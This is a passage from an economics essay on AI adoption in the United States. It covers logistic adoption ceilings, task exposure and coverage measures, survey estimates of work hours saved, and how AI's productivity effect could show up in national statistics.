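| 60% | 0.61 | 41% | 33.7% | 42.2% | 53.4% |
| 100% | 0.50 | 25% | 35.1% | 47.2% | 71.0% |

Depending on the curve, adoption is nearly complete or has barely started. Waiting a year would help rule out the 30% ceiling, but the other two forecasts for October 2027 are only 1.4 points apart.

Using two data points keeps the arithmetic simple, but the full series of 24 surveys, all with the same question, shows more about the curve's shape. Average AI use in successive groups of six surveys was 17.9%, 18.9%, 20.8% and 23.3%. The increases were 1.0, 1.9 and 2.5 percentage points, so growth was speeding up.

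Adoption grew faster around 22% than around 20%. Growth on a logistic curve is fastest at half the ceiling, so this implies a ceiling above roughly 42%. It counts against the 30% ceiling, because growth on that curve peaks at 15% and should have been slowing throughout. The 30% curve also lies above all 22 surveys between the two endpoints, by 1.1 points on average, while the curves for 60% and 100% lie about 0.7 points too high.

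The extra data do not establish a ceiling. Percentage growth also rose between the groups, from 6% to 10% to 12%, whereas on any logistic curve it falls continuously. Fitting a logistic curve to these surveys with the ceiling left free would therefore produce an estimated ceiling above 100%, which is impossible. Part of the acceleration may come from the Census Bureau's new sample, which supplied the last six surveys, but growth had already sped up within the old sample.

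National figures also combine industries and firm sizes that may follow different curves. Griliches noted that a sum of logistic curves is not usually logistic, and that mixing unlike areas lowers the estimated slope. The slope for Illinois as a whole was 0.79, lower than in seven of its nine districts. Fitting large and small firms separately would reduce this problem for AI, but the data would be noisier.

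### How far early fits go wrong

Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, found consistent errors when the Bass model and similar models are fitted to unfinished data. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of adopters in the last period observed, which makes diffusion look nearly finished whenever someone measures it. The estimated strength of imitation tended to fall as analysts added later years, and it also fell as the estimated ceiling rose. The three AI curves show a similar trade-off, with a slope of 1.37 at the lowest ceiling and 0.50 at the highest.

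In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis measured the uncertainty in logistic fits by fitting about 35,000 curves to artificial data with known ceilings and added random errors. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one in nine cases out of ten.

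The rule is hard to apply to a technology that is still spreading, because knowing whether the data cover half the curve requires knowing the ceiling. The Census figures are accurate enough, but if the ceiling is 60%, they cover only the range from 29% to 41% of it. The simulated data followed a true logistic curve, which actual technologies may not, so 20% is an optimistic estimate of the error.

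Choosing a different S-curve does not solve the problem either. In 1998 Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam collected 29 forecasting models and sorted them into three classes by when growth peaks. In tests on simulated data, they could often identify the right class but not the best model within it. Averaging forecasts from several plausible models tended to give more accurate results than the individual models. This reduces the risk of picking a bad formula, but the models are all fitted to the same early data, which contain little information about the ceiling, so their average can still be wrong even when it is precise.

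### Ceilings from outside the curve

The remedy is to set the ceiling, or a range for it, using information from outside the adoption series. One source is firms' expectations. Firms' six-month forecasts from late 2025 were close to actual use, but earlier ones were less accurate. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023 firms expected AI use to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%.

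Six months is too short to reveal a ceiling because the three curves' forecasts for early April 2027 are still close, at 27.0%, 29.1% and 29.6%. Asking firms about the next three years would distinguish the curves, though firms may not know the answer.

When the Census Bureau asked firms in the winter of 2023–24 why they did not plan to use AI, the most common reason was that it did not apply to their business. The share of firms giving that answer is a rough estimate of how many the current ceiling excludes. Surveys need to repeat the question as products improve, because a firm with no use for a chatbot may have a use for an agent that handles its invoices.

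Adoption among the groups that are furthest ahead can also help estimate the ceiling. If firms of every size eventually reached the current rate among firms with 250 or more employees, the national rate would be about 41%. That is a minimum for the ceiling if small firms are only lagging behind large ones, but small firms may have a lower ceiling. Similarly, an analyst who applied Iowa's ceiling for hybrid corn to Louisiana in 1945 would have forecast 100% adoption, almost twice Griliches's later estimate.

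Earlier technologies can suggest a ceiling in the same way if they resemble the new one in cost and usefulness. Using several is safer than choosing one, because the choice largely determines the estimate.

The estimate should be a range, whatever the sources. For AI use by American firms, the acceleration in the Census series suggests a ceiling above about 42%, and no ceiling can exceed 100%. Adoption was 24.6% in October 2026, so between 25% and 59% of final adoption had occurred by then. That range assumes a logistic curve and a fixed ceiling, and a threshold model with uneven costs would widen it.

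### Lags and intensity across countries

The adoption curve of a country that adopted early may not be a reliable guide for the rest. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, measures adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lags varied widely, and they shortened by about four years for each decade later that a technology was invented. Comin and Hobijn calculate that differences in lags account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

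Applying the lag from an older technology to a new one will therefore probably produce a forecast that is too slow. The date a technology arrives is also a poor guide to how much people use it afterwards. Comin and Mestieri separated the two in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018). In their model a longer lag moves a country's curve to the right, while less intensive use moves it down.

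Over two centuries, adoption lags in poor countries have converged with those in rich ones, but the gap in intensity of use has widened. A telephone network can reach a poor country soon after a rich one and still carry far fewer calls per person for decades. Comin and Mestieri attribute much of the nineteenth-century divergence in incomes to lags, and the twentieth-century divergence to intensity.

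Measuring intensity also changes the shape of the curve. Comin, Hobijn and Emilie Rovito assembled data on about 115 technologies for *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (2006), and found that technologies do not follow a logistic path once the data include how much people use them. The number of adopters has a limit, because a firm either uses electricity or does not, but the amount of electricity per firm can keep growing for a century. A logistic ceiling therefore suits the adoption rate but not forecasts of hours of AI use or tokens.

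### AI compared with the PC and the internet

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Bick, Blandin and Deming made the best-known comparison of AI's adoption curve with earlier ones. They modelled their questions on those the US Census Bureau had used for computers since 1984, so that the answers would be comparable. They then lined up the technologies by years since each one's first mass-market product, taking these to be the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995 and ChatGPT in 2022.

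In a February 2025 revision of the paper, 39.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI after two years. The internet had reached about 20% after two years, and the PC about 20% after three. The gap with the PC came from use outside work, where the rates were 34% for generative AI and 5% for the PC. Rates at work were almost equal, at 27% for generative AI after two years and 25% for the PC after three.

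The result depends on the starting years, which Bick and colleagues chose partly by asking ChatGPT. They acknowledge that three popular home computers had gone on sale in 1977, and counting from then, the PC took seven years to reach 25% at work instead of three. Generative AI could also be dated earlier, because OpenAI had been selling access to its GPT-3 text model since 2020. Counting from that year, generative AI took four years to reach 27% at work. It is ahead of the PC either way, by one year with the original dates and by three with the earlier ones.

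A fairer test is how long each technology took to climb between similar levels, regardless of launch date. Autor, Katz and Krueger, who studied computers and wages in the 1990s, reported that the share of American workers using a computer on the job rose from 25% in 1984 to 37% in 1989. Weekly use of generative AI at work rose from 28.2% to 39.2% in less than two years, so on this measure AI is spreading more than twice as fast as computers did.

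The comparison with the PC also depends on the data vintage, the version of a statistic available on a given date. For late 2024, the February 2025 version put overall use at 40% and weekly use at work at 23%. The version published in *Management Science* raised these figures to 45% and 27%. Its summary describes adoption at work as faster than the PC's, whereas the earlier summary described it as equally fast.

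Later figures still show generative AI spreading much faster than the internet did. The St. Louis Fed's *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025) puts use for any purpose at 54.6% of working-age adults after three years, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports 62% in May 2026. The internet took about seven years to reach 60%.

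Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* compared ChatGPT with a longer list of technologies. Adoption times had been shrinking for decades, and extending that trend to 2022 gave a median adoption time of about ten years. Weekly use of ChatGPT reached 10% of Americans in just under two years and 30% about six months later. These figures count individuals, while older series often count households, so the two are not strictly comparable.

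Much of AI's fast adoption reflects its low cost. Early PCs were expensive, and the internet needed a modem and a subscription, whereas anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. In the threshold account, a low price brings in people who gain very little, so an adoption rate of 40% implies a smaller average benefit for AI than it did for the PC. The low share of generative AI users who use it every day is consistent with this.

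The PC also shows how poorly early adoption speed predicts a ceiling. In October 2003, 22 years after the IBM PC came out, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 55.5% of American workers used a computer at work. If generative AI stopped at the same level, its 39.2% would already be about 70% of final adoption. But computer use kept growing after 2003, and people can use chatbots away from a desk, so 55.5% works better as the low end of a range for workers than as a forecast.

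## Measuring the tasks covered and the time saved so far

Analysts can also estimate a technology's effect so far task by task. Bick and colleagues write the gain in output as a sum over all the tasks in the economy:

gain in output = Σ (ω × a × g)

For each task, ω is its share of all work, a is the share of the people doing it who use AI for it, and g is how much more productive those people become. Suppose preparing reports makes up 2% of all work, 60% of the people who prepare them use AI, and AI makes those people 30% more productive. Using AI for this task then raises output by 0.36% (2% × 60% × 30%). If nobody uses AI for a task, the gain from that task is zero, however well AI could do it.

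Measures of task coverage show which tasks AI has reached, but they leave out g. Surveys of time saved estimate the whole sum without breaking it down by task.

### Observed exposure

Task exposure is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory compared exposure with what people do with Claude, the company's family of AI models. They call their measure observed exposure.

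Massenkoff and McCrory started from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists the tasks of about 800 occupations. For each task they took a rating that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. A task is rated 1 if a large language model alone could at least double the speed of doing it, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Massenkoff and McCrory counted a task rated 0.5 or 1 as covered if it appeared often enough in work-related use of Claude. Tasks that Claude carries out automatically get full weight, and tasks in which it assists a person get half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

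An invented job shows the arithmetic.

| Task | Share of time | Rating | Use of Claude | Adds to exposure | Adds to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing routine code | 30% | 1 | Automated | 30% | 30% |
| Writing documentation | 20% | 1 | Assisted | 20% | 10% |
| Testing with linked tools | 20% | 0.5 | Too rare to count | 10% | 0% |
| Meeting clients | 30% | 0 | None | 0% | 0% |
| Whole job | 100% | | | 60% | 40% |

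For computer and mathematical occupations as a group, Anthropic puts exposure at 94% and coverage at 33%. Computer programmers have the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have no coverage because their tasks hardly ever appear in the data.

Some of the gap between exposure and coverage comes from obstacles outside the technology, such as legal limits, missing software and the need for a person to check the result. For example, authorising drug refills is fully exposed under the 2023 rating, but Massenkoff and McCrory never observed Claude doing it.

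### Why coverage is not a realised share

In computing work, coverage is 33% and exposure is 94%. Their ratio, 35%, can't be read as the share of AI's eventual effect that has already been delivered, if only because the two measures use different weights. Suppose a language model could speed up every task in an occupation unaided, making exposure 100%. If everyone in the occupation used AI for every task, but always as an assistant, coverage would be 50%. The ratio would then be a half, even though use could not increase any further.

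The usage data also come from a single provider whose customers do a lot of coding. Work done with ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot isn't counted, which lowers measured coverage. Sorting conversations into tasks adds another error, because the sorting software has the text but usually not the user's occupation. Bick and colleagues found that it tends to choose generic tasks. More than 15% of ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's data are classified as editing written materials, a task that O*NET lists only for occupations that employ 2.4% of workers. Most people who edit do it as part of another task, such as drafting a contract.

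Providers' figures therefore disagree with each other and with surveys. Across 332 groups of tasks, the correlation between shares of use is only 0.08 for Anthropic's and Microsoft's data, and 0.34 for Anthropic's data and the Real-Time Population Survey. Bick and colleagues conclude that measures of occupational exposure built from providers' logs, including Massenkoff and McCrory's, are probably inaccurate.

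The results can differ widely. By Anthropic's measure, for example, 67% of a data entry keyer's job is covered, but only 26.7% of keyers in the survey use generative AI at work. Both figures could be right if companies automate data entry with software that keyers never use. The measure may also be counting conversations from other occupations as data entry.

The exposure rating describes models from early 2023, and Massenkoff and McCrory suggest updating it. An update could hardly raise the figure for computing, which is already 94%, so the ratio cannot reflect how much better newer models do the same tasks. Applying the rating also takes a good deal of judgement. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico had three leading models rate identical tasks by the same rules, and the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest.

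Coverage doesn't measure value. A task counts as covered once enough use of Claude falls under it, whether AI saves a few seconds or a whole day, and whether most people who do the task use AI or only a few. The share of time saved looks much smaller than the share of tasks covered. In late 2024, workers in computer and mathematical occupations used generative AI in nearly 12% of their hours and said it saved them 2.5% of their time.

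Anthropic last updated its index of Claude usage in June 2026, but the 33% dates from March and draws on the four index reports before that. Observed exposure would be more useful as a series. If Anthropic recalculated it every few months with the same rating and weights, the change would show how fast use was spreading to new tasks, though the level would still be hard to interpret.

### Asking workers about their tasks

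A survey is a better source for the adoption rate within each task (a in the formula). In the Real-Time Population Survey, Bick and colleagues show each worker the ten most important tasks of their occupation. The worker ticks the tasks they do, then those they regularly use generative AI for. Nearly 14,000 workers answered between August 2025 and May 2026.

Adoption was highest for reading documents to gather technical information, at 61.3%. Exposure ratings explained between 7% and 44% of the differences in adoption between tasks, depending on the rating. In clerical jobs, adoption fell furthest below the level that exposure predicted. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries used generative AI, compared with a predicted 61%, probably because they handle confidential records.

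Chat logs show how AI use divides among tasks, but they cannot supply these rates because they contain nothing about people who don't use AI. Estimating a gain in output from the logs also requires the share of all work that involves AI, which has to come from a survey.

The survey also leaves out tasks below the top ten and AI that workers don't notice inside other software. It records whether people do a task but not how many hours it takes. The gain per task, g, has to come from experiments or from workers' own estimates of the time they save.

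### Hours saved

*The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (St. Louis Fed, 2025) describes how the same survey estimates the time saved. Workers who used generative AI for their job in the previous week report how many hours they worked that week and estimate how many extra hours the same work would have taken without AI. Dividing the extra hours by the hours worked gives each person's saving. Averaging over all workers, including those who don't use AI, gives the share of work hours saved in the whole economy.

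In November 2024, users saved an average of 5.4% of their work hours, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. A third of them said they had saved an hour or less, and a fifth said four hours or more. Across all workers, the saving was 1.4%. The researchers later changed the order of the questions and revised the 2024 results, and the series now on the FRED Blog begins at 1.6%. The series reached 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

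Dividing these figures by the share of workers who used AI in the previous week gives the time saved per user, assuming users and non-users work similar hours. It was 5.7% at the start (1.6 ÷ 28.2) and 5.6% at the end (2.2 ÷ 39.2). So almost all of the increase came from new users, although the models improved a lot over those two years. Later adopters may gain less, which would hide any improvement among early adopters. The answers are also imprecise, since few people know to within half an hour how long last week's work would have taken without AI.

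The time saved per hour of AI use fell. At the start, workers used AI in 4.1% of all hours and saved time equal to 1.6% of all hours, or 0.39 hours per hour of use. By 2026 they saved 0.35 hours per hour of use, and the additional use over the period saved only about 0.27 hours per hour (0.6 ÷ 2.2). Multiplying today's saving per hour by a forecast of future use would therefore overstate the time saved, unless better models reverse the decline.

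### From hours saved to output

The St. Louis Fed published an estimate in November 2025 that savings of 1.6% of all work hours imply a smaller rise in labour productivity, of up to 1.3% since the release of ChatGPT. The researchers used a standard model of production and combined the hours saved with data on hours worked and wages. The estimate is reported here from Vistage, a membership organisation for chief executives.

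A textbook version of such a model gives almost the same result. The table assumes that saved hours are worth 20% more than average, because people in highly paid occupations use AI more and their hours are worth more. Each 1% increase in labour then raises output by only about two thirds of 1%, in line with labour's share of costs, because the workers have no more equipment than before.

| Step | St. Louis Fed's 2025 estimate | Second quarter of 2026 |
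|---|---|---|
| Share of work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Adjusted for pay (× 1.2) | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| Adjusted for labour's share (× 2/3) | 1.3% | 1.8% |

The second column applies the same steps to the latest survey figure and puts the effect so far at up to 1.8% of output.

The words "up to" are needed because the conversion is right only if workers estimate their savings correctly and spend every saved hour on equally useful work. Other errors make the estimate too low. A company may automate a task completely and lay off the people who did it, and a survey of workers cannot capture that gain, as Greg Cancelada notes in the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* (2025). The survey also leaves out improvements in quality, which some users get instead of extra time.

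### Reported and measured speed

The best-known evidence against self-reports is a randomised trial published in 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced software developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them 20% faster. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* by Alex Imas summarises this trial along with many others.

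The trial was small, and AI coding tools have improved too much since then for the 19% to be a usable estimate of their effect today. The more lasting result is that developers who knew their work well were still wrong about whether the tools saved them time. Workers who answer the Real-Time Population Survey have to make the same kind of judgement about a whole week.

Other trials suggest that reported savings are about right on average. Among nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, those with an AI tool completed 26% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. Customer support staff at a software company resolved 14% to 15% more issues per hour with AI. The St. Louis Fed's first conversion implied that workers were 33% more productive in each hour they used AI, which the researchers found was in line with the average of several experiments.

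But experimenters tend to choose tasks that suit AI, and many train the participants, as Imas notes. The average gain in such trials is therefore probably higher than in ordinary use. If ordinary workers report gains as large as those in the trials, they may well be overstating them.

### Leisure and rework

Saved time raises output only if people use it to produce something. A worker who saves an hour and spends it reading the news at their desk produces the same output in the same recorded hours, so productivity doesn't change. If the worker goes home after 39 hours instead of 40, output per hour rises by 2.6%. Economists call the first case on-the-job leisure. The St. Louis Fed thinks it is most likely where employers don't know that their staff use AI, and Alexander Bick expects it to decline as firms learn what the tools can do and ask for more work.

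Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to administrative data. Where employers provided chatbots and training, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Two years after ChatGPT came out, AI had no detectable effect on earnings, recorded hours or wages, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2%. The study did not measure output, so the workers may have produced more for the same pay. A time saving as small as the American average would also fall within that 2% margin.

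Rework is harder for a survey to detect because someone else often has to do it. In the trial with 5,000 developers, the share of software builds that succeeded fell by 5.5 percentage points. In another experiment, with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, those using AI finished suitable tasks about 25% faster. On tasks beyond the AI's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than colleagues without it. A consultant who hands in a wrong answer early will report time saved, and the manager who corrects it is unlikely to subtract the lost time from anyone's figure.

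McCrory says in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks people give it, which makes human oversight more valuable on those tasks.

### Bottleneck tasks

Even a correct estimate of time saved can overstate the gain in output if bottleneck tasks, the weak links in a process, hold up the rest of the work. Within a single job the arithmetic is simple. If a share s of the working time goes k times faster, the time the whole job takes becomes

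(1 − s) + s / k

A programmer who spends 30% of the week writing code and begins writing it twice as fast can do the same work in 85% of the time, so output per hour rises by 18%. If writing code took no time, output per hour would still rise by only 43%, because the other 70% of the week is meetings, reviews and planning.

Workers' reports already allow for this, since they estimate the saving over the whole week, but they don't allow for bottlenecks in other people's jobs. Suppose a group of programmers writes ten changes a week and their reviewers can check eleven. AI lets the programmers write fifteen in the same time, so each change takes a third less time to write. The company can still release only eleven, so its output rises by just 10% and the other four changes wait for review.

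Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on its own queues of AI work waiting for people. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person to respond, and that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

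Anthropic's employees still wrote more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person, and individual employees produced more as they took on new tools. Anthropic sells these tools, which gives it an interest in reporting gains from them but not in exaggerating the delays. Its staff also use AI far more than a typical workforce, so other companies may run into these bottlenecks later.

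Companies can ease a bottleneck by moving people to it or changing who checks what. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. Until companies make this complementary investment, output lags behind the hours saved.

### What executives report

Senior executives see much less effect from AI than their workers do. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% said AI had had no effect on their firm's labour productivity over the past three years, and more than 90% saw no effect on employment. On average they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, while American executives expected 2.25%.

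If 89% of firms had in fact gained nothing, the other 11% would have needed an average gain of about 12% to bring the overall gain to 1.3%. Few firms are likely to have gained that much. It is more plausible that many firms had small gains and their executives reported none.

A small gain is easy to miss. Even the full 1.8%, spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT came out, is about half a per cent a year. Yotzov and colleagues defined labour productivity as sales per employee, which can easily move by more than that when prices or demand change. If competitors adopt AI too and cut their prices, output per worker can rise while sales per worker stay the same. The workers in the American survey compare last week with how the same week would have gone without AI, which executives cannot do from their accounts.

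Errors in the workers' figures shrink the gain further. If a third of the reported saving is not real, and leisure, rework and bottlenecks absorb half of the rest, the effect so far is about 0.6% of output instead of 1.8%. Both discounts are guesses, but they show how workers can honestly report saving hours every week while almost nothing reaches the company's results.

In a 2026 study that Imas summarises, Salomé Baslandze and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives, asking finance chiefs for amounts. The answers implied that AI raised revenue per worker in 2025 by about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services and by about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. Workers' reports imply a gain of the same order of magnitude, roughly 0.3% of output a year, since the share of hours saved rose by 0.6 percentage points between late 2024 and mid-2026.

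The finance chiefs also believed AI had raised productivity by much more than their revenue figures implied. Baslandze and colleagues think the extra output may not have arrived yet. It is equally possible that executives overrate AI for the same reasons the developers in the METR trial did.

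## Looking for the effect in productivity statistics

Workers' reports imply that AI has recently added about 0.3% a year to American output. If the reports are right, national productivity statistics should include that gain, whether or not executives have noticed it. Economists look for it by starting with total growth and estimating how much the technology could explain. They can split growth by type of capital, compare industries that use the technology to different degrees, or test whether the growth trend has changed.

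### Growth accounting by type of capital

Growth accounting can isolate the contribution of one kind of asset, such as computers or software:

contribution = (asset's share of income × growth of the asset per hour worked) + (producers' share of output × producers' TFP growth)

The first term is the use effect, which comes from firms having more of the asset per hour of work. The second is the production effect, which comes from the industry that makes the asset becoming more efficient.

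Suppose that software earns 6% of all income and that software per hour worked grows by 10% a year. Using software then adds 0.6 percentage points to labour productivity growth. If software producers account for 4% of output and their TFP grows by 5% a year, producing software adds another 0.2 points. Both shares are small when a technology is new, so even very fast growth adds little at first. Steam engines reached 4% of British output only in the 1860s, about a century after the technology appeared.

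Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, applied this method to American businesses outside farming. Labour productivity grew by 0.8% a year from 2012 to 2017 and by 2.0% a year from 2017 to 2024. Software, including the research behind it, accounted for half of the later growth and half of the 1.2-point acceleration, so its contribution rose from about 0.4 points a year to about 1 point.

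Bontadini and colleagues conclude that AI's effect is already visible in productivity statistics. They argue that machine learning changed how people make software, and that progress sped up after 2017, when Google researchers published the design behind today's language models. They expect AI to show up in the statistics sooner than steam did, because software was already a large industry when AI arrived.

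But software includes payroll systems, databases and everything else that companies buy or write, not just AI. ChatGPT came out only in late 2022, and few American firms used AI in the following year. For most of 2017–2024, the growth in software probably came more from cloud services and remote work than from generative AI.

The figure also leaves out some of AI's contribution. Chips and data centres count as other kinds of capital, and a free chatbot earns no income, so any gain from using one appears in the TFP of the user's industry. Software's estimated contribution of half of productivity growth is therefore neither an estimate of AI's contribution nor a strict upper limit on it.

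### Comparing industries by their use of AI

If AI raises productivity, industries that use it more should have gained more. The usual test fits a line across industries:

change in productivity growth = α + β × AI adoption rate

Here β is the extra growth that goes with each additional point of adoption, and α is whatever all industries have in common.

In the Kansas City Fed study *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) fitted a similar line to the level of productivity growth between late 2023 and mid-2025. On average, productivity grew about 2 percentage points a year faster in industries where AI adoption was 10 percentage points higher. Adoption explained 19% of the variation in growth between industries.

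That slope is too steep to be the effect of AI. The share of firms using AI averaged roughly 6% or 7% over the period, so a slope of 0.2 would mean AI added about 1.3 percentage points of growth a year, four times what workers' reports imply. More likely, industries that were already growing quickly also took up AI early.

The information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres, shows why the earlier growth rate matters. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that the sector's output per worker rose 13.7% over the year to the second quarter of 2026, against 2.17% for the whole economy. But the sector had averaged 7.68% a year since 2010, so only the extra 6 points could be new, and a single year's growth is volatile.

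Those 6 points could still add about 0.4 points to national growth. The information sector employs 1.8% of workers, but each produced about four times the average in early 2024, so the sector makes up roughly 7% of output. Some of the added growth would be a production effect, because the sector includes companies that sell AI and rent out computing power. That part would not show that their customers have become more productive.

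Çakır Melek and Miller also tested whether AI adoption explained which industries had increased their contribution to national productivity growth since the 2010s. It explained only 3% of the variation between industries. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although manufacturers use less AI. Productivity gains were also more concentrated than in the 2010s. The weakest contributors, which together produce 64% of output, added nothing on balance.

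Chad Syverson ran a similar test for the Economic Innovation Group and found a positive relationship too weak to rule out chance. The correlation more than doubles without retail, where productivity sped up despite low AI use. A result that depends so much on one industry is weak evidence about AI's effect on productivity.

*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the pattern is not peculiar to America. Industries with higher AI adoption had faster productivity growth in both Europe and the United States, by a similar amount, so American conditions alone are less likely to explain the pattern. Traits that an industry has everywhere could still explain it, such as the information industry's long record of fast growth, and Bick and colleagues say that they do not establish causality.

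AI may raise productivity, but productive firms may also have more money to spend on AI, and well-managed firms may be better at both adopting it and raising output. *Mind the Gap* finds that AI adoption is closely linked to how firms manage their staff. A better test would compare firms that adopted AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their productivity, such as a rule that delayed its use in one country.

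Even a perfect comparison of industries would miss gains that they all share. If AI raised productivity by 1% in every industry, β would be zero and the whole gain would be included in α, along with every other common influence. The comparison can therefore show how AI's effect differs between industries, but it cannot measure the total effect.

### How long a change in trend takes to show

The total effect should eventually appear as faster growth for the economy as a whole. Quarterly growth jumps around so much that the change takes years to see. If growth has a standard deviation of σ points, the average of n quarters has a standard error of σ/√n. A rise of d points in the trend is two standard errors away from zero when

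n = (2σ / d)²

A common rule of thumb puts the standard deviation of quarterly productivity growth at 3 percentage points, measured at annual rates. A 1-point rise in trend growth would then take (2 × 3 / 1)² = 36 quarters, or nine years, to put average growth two standard errors above the old trend.

Recent data are somewhat less volatile. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released in September, growth in output per hour ranged from −0.9% to 5.2% over the ten quarters from early 2024 to mid-2026. The standard deviation was about 2 points, which shortens the time needed to detect a 1-point rise to 16 quarters.

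| Rise in the trend | Wait if σ = 3 | Wait if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 point | 9 years | 4 years |
| 0.7 points (1.5% to 2.2%) | 18 years | 8 years |
| 0.3 points (implied by workers' reports) | 100 years | 44 years |

The middle row shows the acceleration that Syverson dates from mid-2022. After 17 quarters it is about 1.4 standard errors from zero, so chance could still explain it. The bottom row shows that an effect as large as the one workers report would be undetectable in national data for decades, so a flat productivity trend is not evidence against a gain of that size.

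These waits are rough estimates, partly because ten quarters without a recession are a small sample for estimating σ. The formula also treats the old trend as known. If an analyst has to estimate it from the 48 quarters of the previous business cycle, and growth varied as much then, the 16-quarter wait becomes 24 quarters. On the other hand, the true wait may be shorter, because a weak quarter often follows a strong one as errors in the level of output or hours reverse. Growth measured over four quarters stayed between 2.0% and 3.3% throughout the ten quarters, a narrower range than independent quarters would normally produce.

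Forecasters cannot wait that long. The Congressional Budget Office first included a productivity gain from AI in its baseline in February 2026. It estimates that a persistent error of 0.1 percentage points in annual productivity growth would change federal deficits over ten years by about $300 billion.

### Estimating the odds of a high-growth period

Regime-switching models treat trend productivity growth as alternating between a low and a high rate. Economists use them to estimate both rates, the chance of moving from one to the other, and the probability that the economy is now in the high state. They can estimate that probability even when the data don't yet show a clear result. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) describes a model by the economists James Kahn and Robert Rich, in which the two rates are 1.3% and 3.0% a year.

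Kahn and Rich improve the odds of detecting a change by adding real wages and consumption per hour worked, which follow productivity over the long run. They also include hours worked to help separate the business cycle from the trend. In tests using only the data available at the time, the model detected the speed-up of 1997 and the slowdown of 2005 within about two years, consistent with the 6 to 13 quarters that the formula above gives for a gap of 1.7 points.

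The model has also given false alarms, mostly around turning points such as the 2007–2009 recession. And its extra series may respond late. Reuters' *Fed's Williams* (2026) reports that New York Fed president John Williams said in May 2026 that expectations adjust only gradually when productivity growth changes. If households don't yet expect higher incomes, their spending won't reflect a new trend.

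A simplified calculation shows how the probability in such a model changes with new data. Suppose an analyst starts with a 40% chance of the high-growth state, and average growth over four quarters has a standard error of 1 point (2 / √4). If growth over the next year is 3.0%, it equals the high trend and is 1.7 standard errors above the low one, so the probability rises to 74%. If growth is 2.1%, it is 0.8 standard errors above the low trend and 0.9 below the high one, so the probability falls only slightly, to 38%.

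The United States recorded the same 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, which makes any effect of AI hard to identify in these data.

Published estimates differ accordingly. Kahn and Rich's model gave 41% in November 2024. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) ran a related model on data to the end of 2025 and got 57% from labour productivity but only 21% from TFP. When the bank's economists cut the data off at 1997, with a boom already under way, the results were similarly mixed, and labour productivity again gave the higher estimate. A boom today is therefore plausible, but the model would also give mixed results at the start of a false boom.

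### Where the American figures stand

US output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the latest quarter, but only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that nonfarm productivity grew 2.1% over the year.

| Measure | Period | Growth a year |
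|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, non-farm business | Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
| Output per hour, non-farm business | End of 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.1% |
| Output per hour, non-farm business | End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| Output per hour, non-farm business | 1947 to mid-2026 | 2.1% |
| TFP, private non-farm business | 2025 | 0.8% |
| TFP adjusted for utilisation | Year to first quarter of 2026 | 0.07% |

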